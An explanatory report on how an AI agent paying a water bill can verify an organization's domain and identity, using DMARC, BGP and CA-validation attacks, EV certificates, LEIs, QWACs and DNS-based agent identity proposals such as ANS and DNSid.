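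Organizations publish DMARC records much more often than they enforce them. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* measured the million most popular domains in July 2026. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026), both from email security companies, covered larger samples. The last column of the table gives the share of all domains in each sample whose DMARC policy is quarantine or reject.

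| Measurement | Domains | Publish a DMARC record | Enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 25.8% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top 1 million | 45.8% | 21.5% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| DMARCguard, 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% |

The definitions of enforcement differ slightly, but the broadest sample has the lowest rate. A local water company's domain is more likely to resemble the domains in that sample than the 100,000 most popular ones. The share of DMARC domains that enforced a policy also fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before Berezin's July measurement.

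Requirements from large email providers have mostly produced DMARC records that don't ask receivers to block forged mail. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to have a DMARC record in 2024, but they accept a policy of "none", and Berezin found an identical minimal "none" record on 58,064 domains. A stricter US government rule worked better. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) recounts that in 2017 the government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to "reject" within a year. Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months.

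An organization can also use SPF to declare that a domain never sends email. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of 12 million domains, found more than 200,000 that publish this declaration and list no mail server for incoming messages. An agent that receives a bill from one of these domains can discard it.

### Routing attacks on certificate checks

When a CA checks who controls a domain, an attacker may be able to divert its request as it crosses the internet. Separately run networks use a system called BGP to announce which blocks of internet addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to verify the announcements. If a network falsely announces a small block within someone else's larger one, routers prefer the false route because it is more specific.

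In *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018), Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues used such announcements to get certificates from the five largest CAs. They attacked only their own domains and internet addresses, so no real users were at risk. From a server in London, they announced a block of internet addresses that included their victim server's in Ohio, and waited a few minutes for the route to spread. Then they requested a certificate for the victim's domain. The CA's check went to the London server, which answered it correctly. All five CAs issued certificates without human review, Let's Encrypt in 35 seconds and the slowest in under ten minutes.

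In a subtler version, the researchers forwarded all traffic except the CA's to the victim, so the website kept working while they obtained the certificate. They then used the certificate to read traffic that visitors' software had encrypted for the real site, as little as 35 seconds after the false announcement.

Birge-Lee and colleagues estimated from 1.8 million certificates that 72% of domains were open to this attack from any network in the world. The other domains already used the smallest block that most networks accept, so an attacker could only announce a block of the same size. In that case some networks follow the false route and others the true one. To measure how well a domain would hold up, the researchers calculated its resilience:

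resilience = p(v,t) / (p(v,t) + p(v,a))

Here p(v,t) is the number of equally good routes from the CA to the real network, and p(v,a) is the number to the attacker. A resilience of 1 means that the CA's check always reaches the real site. Averaged over possible attackers and ten large CAs, half of the domains had a resilience below 57%. But an attacker can choose which CA to ask, and with the weakest of the ten, half of the domains had a resilience below 30%, which means at least a 70% chance of a successful attack.

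The researchers proposed that CAs repeat each check from several places on the internet. If a false route has affected only some networks, the results will differ and the CA can refuse to issue the certificate. Let's Encrypt began testing the idea soon afterwards, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) made it compulsory. The ballot states that attackers had already used false routes to obtain certificates and impersonate HTTPS websites, and cites accounts of incidents at KLAYswap and Celer Bridge, two cryptocurrency services. According to the Swiss CA SwissSign, CAs have had to use at least two remote locations, at least 500 kilometers apart, since September 2025, and the minimum rises to five in December 2026.

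Checking from several places doesn't help if the false route has spread everywhere, as a route covering a smaller block of addresses can. Network operators can partly defend against this. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) explains that the holder of an address block can publish a signed record of which network may announce it, and that networks checking these records usually discard announcements that conflict with them. But not all networks check, and an attacker can make the route's origin look correct by claiming to be a stop on the way to the real network.

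A domain owner can also use DNSSEC to prevent an attacker from forging the TXT record in a DNS challenge. But many CAs also accept a file on the website as proof of control, and an attacker who diverts the website's traffic can supply that file without changing the DNS. From March 2027, CAs must obey the new restrictions in CAA records, so the owner of a domain with DNSSEC will be able to block this attack by requiring the DNS challenge.

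Deliberate network hijacks are hard to count. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) identified 220 suspected hijacks, excluding one network's events and some recurring anomalies. When the networks involved were emailed, ten replies confirmed that the events had happened. The explanations included technical errors and changes in who owned the addresses, so a false route isn't necessarily an attack.

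### The .mobi takeover

Bad information about who runs a domain can also mislead a CA. Until recently, some CAs looked up a domain's contact email address in WHOIS, an old public directory of domain registrations, and sent a confirmation link to that address. Each domain ending, such as .com or .mobi, has its own WHOIS server.

watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* describes how researchers at a security company ended up running one of these servers. The operator of .mobi had moved its WHOIS service to a new address and let the old domain, dotmobiregistry.net, expire. The researchers bought it for $20 and started a WHOIS server there on August 30, 2024. Within a week, more than 135,000 systems had sent it 2.5 million queries, because software around the world still contained the old address.

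Some of the queries came from CAs. When the researchers began applying for a certificate for microsoft.mobi, GlobalSign, a large CA, offered whois@watchtowr.com as an address for confirming control. If someone else had bought the domain instead of the researchers, they could have answered such emails for any .mobi website. The owners of those websites had done nothing wrong and would have had no obvious way to notice.

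CAs stopped using this method in July 2025, and they must give up their remaining email and phone checks by March 2028. But an agent might still consult WHOIS to find out who registered a domain. *Rogue Whois servers are a big security risk*, published by SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, warns that many operators have retired their WHOIS servers and that people can re-register some of the abandoned server domains. An agent that needs registration data should find the current server through IANA's official list, as CAs now must, because a server address built into old software may belong to someone else.

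### Abandoned records, expired domains and stolen accounts

Suppose Northfield Water hired a billing company and used a CNAME record to point pay.northfieldwater.example to a page on that company's system. It later changed suppliers but forgot to delete the record. If the billing company lets a new customer claim the old page's name, that customer controls what appears at pay.northfieldwater.example. The customer can also get a certificate for that address, because they can place whatever file a CA asks for on the website.

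This is a subdomain takeover, and it would defeat the domain comparison that helped agents so much in CredLeakBench, because the page sits under the utility's real domain and has a valid certificate. DNSSEC doesn't help either, since the utility did create the alias and sign the record. SPF carries a similar risk if a domain's list still refers to an outside mailing company whose domain has lapsed, because the next owner of that lapsed domain can add servers to the list.

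Sahib and colleagues advise organizations to remove such aliases when they stop using a supplier, and suppliers to tie each alias to a specific customer so that a stranger can't claim it. An agent generally can't tell from outside whether an alias is left over from a former supplier, so it would be safer to pay at an address the utility currently lists than to trust any page whose address ends in northfieldwater.example.

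A whole domain can lapse as well, as dotmobiregistry.net did. If Northfield Water changed its name and stopped paying for the old domain, the next buyer could get certificates for it, send authenticated email from it and receive messages meant for the utility. Stored records and old emails were among the better references in the experiments on recovering from phishing, but an agent can rely on a domain taken from them only while the organization still holds it. For a time, two parties may be able to prove control, since the previous owner's certificates can remain valid for up to 200 days unless someone revokes them. The simplest remedy is for organizations to keep renewing domains they no longer use. Agents can also check a stored domain against a recent bill before paying.

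An organization loses control of its domain most completely when someone steals its account at the registrar, the company through which it registers the domain. The thief can point the domain at a new server, pass a DNS challenge to get a certificate, and replace the list of authorized mail servers. The thief can also remove a CAA record that would have blocked the certificate. Checking from several locations doesn't help, because the false records look the same from everywhere.

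DNSSEC may not stop the thief either. APNIC explains that an automated key change must be signed with a key the domain already uses, but an owner can also log in to a web form and change keys by hand, and so could someone with the owner's password. A registration lock offers better protection because it is meant to block accidental or malicious changes to the registration. An agent has little evidence of a theft unless it remembers the domain's earlier details. If the server, key and payment account all change in the same week, the agent has good reason to phone the number on the paper bill.

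### A lookalike that passes every check

All of these attacks gain control of someone else's domain. A scammer can avoid that work by registering a new domain, such as northfield-water-billing.example.

A scammer who controls northfield-water-billing.example requests a certificate for it, puts the certificate authority's (CA's) token in a DNS TXT record, and has a valid certificate within minutes. The CA repeats the check from five locations and finds the same token each time, because the record is real. The scammer also turns on DNSSEC, publishes a DANE record, and sets the domain's DMARC policy to "reject". Emails from billing@northfield-water-billing.example now pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

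The scammer really controls the domain, so no certificate authority or mail server has made a mistake. Stronger cryptography or checks from more locations would only confirm the scammer's control more firmly.

The scammer's domain could pass more checks than the real one. The utility's domain is probably among the 93% without DNSSEC, and it may well have a DMARC policy of "none". An agent that compared the two domains by counting passed checks would then prefer the scammer's. These checks can reveal an impostor only when the agent already knows which domain the impostor is pretending to use.

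When these checks succeed for northfieldwater.example, the agent can conclude that the statement came from someone who was able to act for that host name, and that nobody altered it on the way. For a web page, this conclusion depends on a check of domain control that a CA may have made months earlier. It answers only one of the five questions an agent has to answer before paying, which is whether the statement comes from whoever controls the domain. It doesn't identify the organization behind the domain or show that a phone number on the page is correct or that anyone at the utility approved the $84.20 charge.

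An agent with the paper bill can still use this to get a current payment address and phone number without relying on search results, as long as it starts from a domain it has good reason to trust.

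## Matching a domain to the organization the user meant

Most users will tell their agent something like "pay Northfield Water" without giving it a paper bill, so the agent will have to work out which organization they mean and which domain it uses.

An agent can use certificates and company registers to find out which legal organization runs the site at a given domain. It can also search for the organization's name to find which organizations use that name and what their websites are. Both searches should lead to the same organization before the agent pays.

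### Extended validation certificates

A domain-validated certificate names only a domain. An extended validation (EV) certificate also names the legal organization that controls the domain. The current rules for issuing one, CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, took effect in August 2026. If a private company applies, the CA has to:

1. find the company in the official register of the place where it was formed, and confirm that it is active and that its legal name matches the application;
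2. obtain its registration number, or its date of formation if the register doesn't assign numbers;
3. confirm that it operates, and that it does business at a physical address and not just a mail drop;
4. confirm that it controls the domain;
5. establish a reliable way to contact it, and verify that the people requesting the certificate have the authority to do so.

The CA normally has to get the registration details from the register itself. A city-run water utility may not appear in any company register, so the CA can confirm its existence with a government database, a higher government body or a judge.

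An agent that connects to a site with an Extended Validation (EV) certificate receives the organization's legal name, place of registration, registration number, and at least the city, state and country where it does business. A standard code in the certificate marks it as EV. The rules for EV certificates state that they are no assurance that the organization is honest, obeys the law or is "safe" to deal with.

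### The second "Stripe, Inc"

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll got a valid EV certificate for "Stripe, Inc", a company he had formed in Kentucky. He could use the same name as the payment processor Stripe, a Delaware company, because every US state runs its own company register. *Final part of phishing with EV* points out that registering a name in Delaware gives a company no exclusive right to it elsewhere.

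Carroll paid $100 to form the company and $77 for the certificate, according to his account quoted in *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018). The work took him less than an hour, and the certificate arrived about 48 hours after he formed the company. The CA, Comodo, issued it for stripe.ian.sh, but Safari hid that address and displayed "Stripe, Inc" instead. *Extended Validation is Broken* (Willison, 2017) quotes Carroll's observation that an attacker wouldn't even need a convincing domain.

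The information in the certificate was correct, and CAs disagreed about what to do. Comodo revoked it in March 2018 and later apologized. In *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (Sectigo, 2018), the company said Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with the certificate and offered him a new one. By then another CA, GoDaddy, had also issued the Kentucky company a certificate and revoked it.

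GoDaddy's decision set off an argument on a Mozilla mailing list, in Hardeman's (2018) thread *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*. Hardeman thought the certificate was misleading because people who see the name "Stripe" expect the payment processor. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla pointed to a rule that requires CAs to revoke misleading certificates. Eric Mill replied that this one accurately described Carroll's company, and asked why the payment processor deserved the name more. Ryan Sleevi worried that a small company could lose its certificate whenever a better-known company with the same name wanted one.

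DigiCert, which also turned Carroll down, had a simpler policy. Rowley and Hollebeek (2018), in *EV Certificates & DigiCert*, explain that the company compared each request with the EV certificates it had already issued and held back any that used another customer's name. The real Stripe was a customer and hadn't given permission. Rowley and Hollebeek acknowledge that the first company to order a certificate could block others with the same name, and that an impostor could go to a different CA.

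### Why browsers stopped displaying the name

In August 2019 Mozilla announced that Firefox would move the company name out of the address bar and into a panel that users had to open. In the announcement, which Thayer (2019) forwarded in *Intent to Ship*, Mozilla cited doubts about whether people notice when such an indicator is missing. It also cited Carroll's certificate and said nobody had found a fix in the 18 months since. Chrome was making the same change, and Safari and Edge had already stopped displaying the name.

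In January 2019, Google researchers hid the company name from 1% of the people using Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who still saw it (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, *The Web's Identity Crisis*, 2019). Each group included millions of installations. Over two weeks, the researchers found no significant difference in how often people left EV sites, submitted forms, filled in saved card details or downloaded files. People who could see the name opened the site-information panel more often, on 0.25% of page loads compared with 0.02%, but some of those clicks may have been accidental.

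This part of the study used genuine sites, so it measured whether people noticed a missing name, not whether a wrong one would fool them. To test that, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a login page for PayPal or HSBC. The country code beside the company's name was correct, missing, or changed to Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The changes did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt logging in. At most 8% of any group mentioned the odd code, and one of them wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

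Certificate companies objected to the browsers' decision. In *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019), the PKI Consortium asked how browsers could protect people's privacy without establishing who was asking for their passwords and card numbers. Peter Gutmann, replying to Thayer's post, argued that a decade of evidence had shown no benefit from EV except to the companies that sold it.

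### What changes when software reads the certificate

The evidence about people is a poor guide to agents, because software can read every field in a certificate each time it connects. Carroll's certificate gave Kentucky as the place of registration, while the payment processor is registered in Delaware. Jakob Bohm, who opposed Mozilla's change, blamed the browser for displaying the company's name and country without the state. If an agent knows it wants the Delaware company with a particular registration number, it can reject the Kentucky one with a few lines of code.

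But the user only said "Stripe", so the agent has to get the state and registration number from another source. If it takes them from a page that Carroll wrote, his certificate will match. With EV, the agent therefore has to find the right registration number instead of the right domain. That is still progress, because official registers publish these numbers, and an impostor who forms a company gets a different number from the real company's.

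An agent that has the right registration number may be able to use it to find the domain. CAs record the certificates they issue in transparency logs, which are public, append-only lists. Rowley and Hollebeek recommend that companies search these logs for their own names to detect fraud. An agent could search for an EV certificate with Northfield Water's registration number and see which domain it covers. The agent would find nothing if the utility had never bought an EV certificate, and it might find a staff login page instead of the customer website.

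The fields also contain mistakes. DigiCert (2026) reported in August that three EV certificates gave the wrong country of registration. One gave the country as Guadeloupe, a French overseas department with its own country code, although the company is in the French national register. DigiCert's software had used the location of the court that held the record. The first of the three certificates had been in use for almost six months when an outsider noticed the error. The report also lists earlier cases, including 322 certificates that another CA, Entrust, issued with the wrong jurisdiction.

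Even a correct registration number can fail an exact comparison if it is formatted differently. CAs had interpreted the old rule for writing these numbers in EV certificates in different ways, so Bonnell (2026), in *Discussion period begins*, proposed a new one. It took effect in July 2026, and a standard format for dates of formation becomes compulsory in September 2027. Until the older certificates expire, an agent should allow for differences in formatting, or it will refuse some genuine companies.

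Few programs seem to use this information. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) noted in its December minutes that software relying on certificates doesn't use the EV extension for organization identifiers, and discussed making it optional. CAs still sell EV certificates, and more than a dozen voted for Bonnell's rule. But browsers no longer display the organization's name, so a local utility has little reason to buy one, and an agent shouldn't treat a missing EV certificate as a sign of fraud.

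### Legal Entity Identifiers

An EV certificate relies on a number from whichever register the company is in. Rowley and Hollebeek suggested adding a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that works the same way worldwide. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a nonprofit set up after the 2008 financial crisis, oversees the organizations that issue LEIs. More than 2.5 million LEIs existed by 2025, mostly because financial rules in many countries require companies to have one before trading securities or derivatives.

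To get an LEI, an organization submits its legal name, address and registration number, and the issuer compares them with the official register. The public record states which register the issuer used and whether the issuer could confirm everything or had to rely partly on what the organization said. It also names any parent company that includes the organization in its accounts. The organization has to renew the record every year, or the record is marked as lapsed.

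The last two characters of an LEI catch typing errors. Software replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, and divides the result by 97. If the remainder isn't 1, the code is wrong. This check doesn't show who is using the code. LEIs are public, so a scammer can copy Northfield Water's onto a fake billing page, and the standard LEI record doesn't include a website to compare with the page's address.

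GLEIF introduced a signed version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), in 2022 to solve the copying problem. It works through a chain of signed credentials:

1. GLEIF authorizes an issuer.
2. The issuer confirms that the organization has a current LEI, checks the identity of its representatives, and has them sign a challenge to prove that they control its keys.
3. The issuer signs a credential that ties the LEI to those keys.
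4. Further credentials can name people and their roles, such as chief financial officer.

An agent that receives a statement signed with the organization's keys can follow the signatures back to GLEIF and check that nobody has revoked any of the credentials. It learns which legal entity signed the statement and, if there is a role credential, the role in which someone acted. A scammer who copies the LEI can't produce the signature. But the vLEI identifies a legal entity, not a domain, so Northfield Water would also have to sign a statement naming northfieldwater.example. vLEIs are also much less common than LEIs, so an agent can't expect a local utility to have one.

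### European certificates and wallets

The EU's version of a certificate that names an organization is the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC). Only providers approved by a national supervisor can issue QWACs, and each country publishes a signed list of its approved providers. A QWAC for a company follows much the same identity rules as an EV certificate and can contain the same errors. One of DigiCert's three faulty certificates was a QWAC. Its organization identifier began with NTRFR, for the French national trade register, followed by the company's number.

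EU law requires browsers to recognize qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) and display the identity they contain. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) examines the disputed history of this requirement. Firefox began recognizing QWACs and displaying their identity information by default in 2026, with version 153 for desktop computers. Mozilla developer Keeler noted in *enable QWACs by default on desktop* that the change didn't apply to Android. An agent that connects without a browser needs its own software to check the certificate against the EU's lists.

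A website can use a QWAC both to secure the connection and to identify the organization, or it can keep its ordinary certificate and link a separate QWAC to it with a signature. Feisty Duck's *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* explains that the site's operator has to make a new link every time the ordinary certificate changes. It also warns that if browsers each support a different method, sites may have to offer both. An agent that supports only one method could miss a valid QWAC.

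The European Commission proposed the European Business Wallet in November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes it as a digital tool that companies, sole traders and public bodies could use to identify themselves, sign documents and exchange official messages. Trusted issuers would provide signed statements of a company's identity and of people's roles in it, and the system would, where appropriate, draw on the network connecting Europe's business registers. A common directory would support the exchange of documents.

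The wallet would also let a company assign rights to employees and others who act for it. That could help with the last of the five questions, whether the organization authorized a request. But under the Council's text, these permissions are technical and don't create or limit anyone's legal powers, so a valid permission might not settle whether a deal binds the company.

The Council adopted its position in June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reported that negotiations could start once the European Parliament had adopted its own. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets* (2026) reported that EU leaders wanted a final agreement by the end of the year. The proposal is mainly for businesses dealing with each other and with public authorities, so an agent that makes purchases for a company would have more use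 for it than one that pays a household's water bill.

### Looking up the name

All of these systems start from a domain, a certificate or a number, so an agent that has only a name has to look up one of these first.

Search engines cover the most organizations, but impostors can buy a top position or plant a false page. An agent can reasonably use a search to collect possible domains, as long as it confirms them elsewhere.

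A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relationships between them. Wikidata, a free one run by the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, can hold an organization's location, official website and LEI in separate fields. Two utilities called Northfield Water would have separate entries, so an agent could easily notice the ambiguity. But almost anyone can edit Wikidata, and a small utility may not be in it. Google's Knowledge Graph is harder for a stranger to edit, but an agent often can't see where a fact in it came from.

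Business listings, such as those on Google Maps, cover local companies much better. The platform may ask an owner to prove a connection to the business by answering a phone call or recording a video of the premises. This shows that someone has access to a phone or a building, which a scammer can arrange for an invented business. The public can also suggest changes to a genuine listing, including its phone number and website.

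Government registers are harder to manipulate, but company registers usually don't list websites. An agent also can't use them to determine which company the user meant, since Carroll's Stripe was as properly registered as the other Stripe. Registers for a single sector are often more useful. The FDIC, for example, publishes the web addresses of the US banks whose deposits it insures. Only verified government bodies can hold a .gov domain, and the US government publishes a list of the organizations that hold them. If Northfield Water belonged to a city and used a .gov domain, the agent could look it up in that list. For a private utility, the agent would need a different register, such as the state regulator's list of water companies, and any website listed there might be out of date.

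### Saved contacts and trust on first use

If the user has paid Northfield Water before, the agent may be able to skip the search and use the domain stored in the user's contacts, password manager or payment history. A scammer can't change those records by buying an ad or writing a blog post. But their reliability depends on how they were saved. Some email programs save new correspondents automatically, so a scammer's address could end up in the contacts under the name "Northfield Water".

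Under trust on first use, software accepts and stores a party's key or domain the first time it deals with that party. On every later visit, it compares the current key or domain with the stored one and raises an alarm if it has changed. SSH, a program that administrators use to control remote computers, has long worked this way. Password managers do something similar when they save a password for one domain and don't offer to fill it in on another.

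The rule protects later payments but not the first. If the agent starts with northfieldwater-billpay.example, it will remember the impostor's domain and warn the user when they later send it to the real site. The agent also can't use the rule to distinguish an attack from a legitimate change, such as a utility moving to a new domain after a merger. It therefore makes sense for an agent to put most of its effort into checking the first payment, for example by asking the user for an old bill, and to treat the first payment after any domain change the same way.

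### Zooko's triangle

Matching a domain to an organization would be easier if each organization had one name that everybody could remember and nobody could fake. In 2001 the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn argued that a naming system can't easily have three properties at once: memorable names, security against anyone making a name lead to the wrong party, and independence from a central authority. The idea became known as Zooko's triangle.

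The conflict arises because memorable names are scarce. Two utilities may both want "Northfield Water", and somebody has to decide who gets it. In the DNS, the registry for each domain ending decides, so names are memorable and fairly secure but depend on central authorities. Display names in email need no authority, but anyone can call themselves "Northfield Water". A digest of a public key also needs no authority, and nobody else can feasibly produce a matching key, but no customer would remember such a long string of random-looking characters.

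The best-known attempt to achieve all three properties relies on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and agree on. Aaron Swartz outlined such a system in January 2011, and Namecoin put a similar idea into practice that year. The first person to register a name gets it, and the network enforces the claim without a central registry. This answers Zooko's argument as stated, but "secure" here means only that everyone agrees who holds the name, and the holder may just be whoever registered it first. When Princeton researchers examined about 120,000 Namecoin names in 2015, they found only 28 that led to substantial content and weren't held by squatters.

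Another approach is a petname system, in which each user chooses private names for the keys or domains they deal with instead of relying on names that mean the same thing to everyone. Phone contacts work similarly, since "Mum" is a different number for each person. Petnames are memorable and secure for the user who chose them, and no authority has to assign them.

Petnames suit agents well because an agent can easily store a 20-character code or a key digest. The user can say "the water company", and the agent can store that phrase with northfieldwater.example, the utility's state and its registration number. But a petname doesn't help until someone has matched it to the right organization, so verifying the organization before the first payment is still difficult. The user also needs a way to transfer the petnames when switching agents.

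### Two companies called Northfield Water

Suppose one Northfield Water, Inc. supplies a town in Ohio and another supplies a town in Oregon. Both are genuine and have EV certificates. The user lives in the Ohio town.

The user's home address can probably identify the company they mean, even though the name can't. The agent looks up who supplies water there, for instance through the state's utility regulator, and finds the company's full legal details. Choosing the company whose certificate lists "Ohio" is less reliable, because a certificate gives the place where a company is registered, which may not be where it operates. The payment processor Stripe, for example, has its head office in California but is registered in Delaware. If the Ohio utility were also registered in Delaware, an agent looking for "Ohio" would reject it.

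With the right state and registration number, the agent can compare both certificates and pick the correct domain. Before it pays, it can then check that the payment page shows the user's service address. If the agent had picked the Oregon utility, where account 5518 belongs to a stranger, the page would show an address in Oregon. An impostor could display an address the user had typed in, so this check is useful only after the agent has settled on the domain.

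If the regulator's records don't help, the agent can ask the user which town the bill is for. That takes a few seconds, and for a first payment it is better than guessing.

### Contractors and franchisees

Companies often operate under names that differ from their legal ones. Thompson and colleagues give the example of mint.com, a personal finance site whose EV certificate named "Intuit Inc." An agent that required the certificate to name "Mint" would have rejected the real site.

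The mismatch is more serious when an organization uses a payment contractor. Suppose Northfield Water hires ClearBill Services, a fictional company, to collect its payments at northfieldwater.clearbill.example. ClearBill's EV certificate correctly names ClearBill, but an unauthorized bill-payment service could also have a genuine certificate in its own name. ClearBill's LEI record wouldn't help either, because it lists parent companies, not customers. As with Doxo, the agent needs confirmation from the biller, here a statement from northfieldwater.example.

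With a franchise, the right organization can depend on the task. For example, a pizza chain called Bella might have a restaurant in the user's town that belongs to Harbor Foods LLC. Harbor Foods can register "Bella Pizza" as a trading name, and the EV rules allow a CA to include it in the certificate after confirming the registration is valid. That confirmation doesn't show that the chain approved Harbor Foods' use of the name. To find out, the agent could check whether the chain's website lists the restaurant.

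Even then, the right company depends on what the user wants. The chain may issue the gift cards, while Harbor Foods takes the orders and owes the refund when a pizza doesn't arrive. A user who says "get my money back from Bella" probably doesn't know there are two companies, so the agent may have to read the receipt to find out which one took the payment.

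## DNS records that name an organization's agents

Northfield Water may answer its customers through its own AI agent. A user's agent would then request the balance and a payment address from the utility's agent, without opening a web page. The user's agent would still have to identify the official endpoint, because anyone can run a program and call it Northfield Water's billing agent.

Agents commonly use two protocols to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to outside tools and services, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents at different organizations negotiate and hand over tasks. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither protocol establishes who is behind an agent or whether to trust it.

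Several proposals from 2026 try to fill this gap with DNS records. In each, an organization publishes a record under its own domain, so someone who doesn't control that domain can't publish one there. Depending on the proposal, the record ties the domain to an address, a key, a software version or a party that accepts responsibility.

### Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is the most elaborate of these proposals. Courtney and colleagues, who include an employee of the domain seller GoDaddy, start with an example in which a payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, but an attacker has registered a lookalike domain and obtained a valid certificate for it. They also worry that a supplier could pass a security audit and then quietly change the model behind the same address.

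Under ANS, an organization registers each agent with a registration authority, a company that checks applicants and records the result:

1. The organization submits the agent's host name, a version number, at least one endpoint and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The authority checks domain control with the same kind of challenge that a CA uses.
3. The authority obtains an identity certificate for the agent, and a server certificate if the organization doesn't already have one.
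4. The authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a public transparency log.
5. The authority sends the organization the certificates and the contents of some DNS records, which the organization then publishes.

The server certificate comes from a public CA and covers the host name, as on any HTTPS site. The identity certificate covers a name that includes the version, such as ans://v1.0.0.northfieldwater.example. Industry rules don't let public CAs put such names in server certificates, so a private CA issues the identity certificate. An agent presents its identity certificate when it contacts another agent. When it answers a call, it presents the server certificate, and the caller finds the version through the log.

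Any change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration. The log therefore records which version the organization declared and when, but not whether the server is running it. Courtney and colleagues leave that check to future work, so a supplier could still change its model after an audit and not register the change.

To make tampering detectable, the log's software computes a digest of every entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until one root digest remains. The operator signs this root. To prove that a log of n entries contains a particular entry, the operator supplies about log2(n) other digests. The visiting agent combines them with the entry's digest and checks that the result equals the signed root. For a billion entries, this takes about 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or less than a kilobyte.

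A visiting agent can check a registration at three levels. At Bronze, it checks only the server's certificate, which any ordinary HTTPS connection requires. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with the domain's DANE record, which depends on DNSSEC. At Gold, it also checks the transparency log. The levels describe what the visiting agent checked, so two agents can reach different levels for the same utility's registration.

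### A lookup for northfieldwater.example

Suppose the user's agent has taken northfieldwater.example from a paper bill, and the utility has registered version 1.0.0 of its billing agent at that name. The domain's DNS records would include these:

```
_ans.northfieldwater.example        TXT
    "v=ans1; version=v1.0.0; p=a2a;
     url=https://northfieldwater.example/.well-known/agent-card.json"
_443._tcp.northfieldwater.example   TLSA
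    3 0 1 (digest of the server certificate)
_ans-badge.northfieldwater.example  TXT
    "v=ans-badge1; version=v1.0.0;
     url=https://log.example/v1/agents/5518"
```

A full check would go like this:

1. The agent reads the _ans record and learns that the billing agent uses A2A and where to find its card, a file that describes the agent and its endpoints.
2. It downloads the card over HTTPS and finds an endpoint on northfieldwater.example.
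3. It connects to the endpoint and confirms that a trusted CA issued the server's certificate for northfieldwater.example. This completes Bronze.
4. It reads the TLSA record, which is the DANE record, and checks its DNSSEC signatures. It then computes the certificate's digest and compares the two. This completes Silver.
5. It follows the _ans-badge record to the log and checks the signatures and the proof that the log contains the entry. It also confirms that the registration is still active and that the entry lists the same certificate. This completes Gold.

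The agent has now confirmed that the program it is contacting runs on a server the domain's controller has registered, so it can ask for the balance on account 5518.

Many checks would stop before this point. If the domain doesn't use DNSSEC, the agent can't use the DANE record and falls back to checking the certificate alone. If the log doesn't respond, the agent falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. Someone who can block access to the log can therefore force a weaker check, so an agent should decide which level a payment needs before it starts checking. The agent also needs its own list of trusted logs. Otherwise, an attacker who forged the _ans-badge record could direct the agent to a log the attacker runs.

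ANS also provides for monitoring services that compare an agent's live DNS records with the log. Courtney and colleagues give an example in which someone changes the _ans record to point to a malicious card. They aim to detect such changes within 24 hours, which could be too late for an agent that pays in the meantime.

If the utility had put its billing agent on a subdomain, the user's agent would first have to find the subdomain. ANS leaves this to independent search services, so the user's agent would have to confirm that any name it got from one ended in northfieldwater.example.

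### DNSid

A check of current DNS records can't show who was responsible for an agent last year. *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) describes an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor wants to know which organization was responsible for the agent and which key it used. By then the certificate may have expired and the domain may have a new owner.

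DNSid, which Ihsanullah developed at the domain company Identity Digital, uses a single TXT record for each agent. The record names the domain of the organization that accepts responsibility and gives addresses for two public keys, a status page and a log. The organization uses one key to sign the record, and the agent uses the other for everyday work such as signing messages.

To check the record, a visiting agent downloads the organization's key over HTTPS and verifies the signature. It then looks in the log for the entry that created the named agent's identity, which both keys must have signed. Finally, it confirms on the status page that the identity is still active. If it can't reach that page, it must not treat the named agent as verified.

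This could solve the problem of payment contractors. ClearBill Services, the fictional company that collects Northfield Water's payments, might run an agent at northfieldwater.clearbill.example with a DNSid record that names northfieldwater.example as the responsible domain. The organization's key would then have to come from northfieldwater.example or a host beneath it, so ClearBill couldn't produce a valid record without the utility's signature. An unauthorized bill-payment service could copy the utility's name into its own record but couldn't sign that record with the utility's key.

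When an agent replaces its everyday key, it uses the old key to sign a log entry that names the new one. Anyone can follow these entries back to the start. If a thief steals the everyday key, the organization can revoke the agent's identity with the organization's own key, but the replacement agent has to start a new identity. The log keeps the old keys, so the auditor can still check the report after the agent is gone.

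DNSid does not yet have a way to carry an identity over when an organization replaces its signing key or another company takes over responsibility. The log preserves the earlier history, but after a merger, Northfield Water would look to a visiting agent much like a thief who had taken over the domain. Ihsanullah lets each visitor decide whether to treat such a change as a fresh start or a warning.

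Ihsanullah also leaves the format of the log to later specifications. Until someone specifies the format, two programs can check the double-signed entry only if their makers have privately agreed on one.

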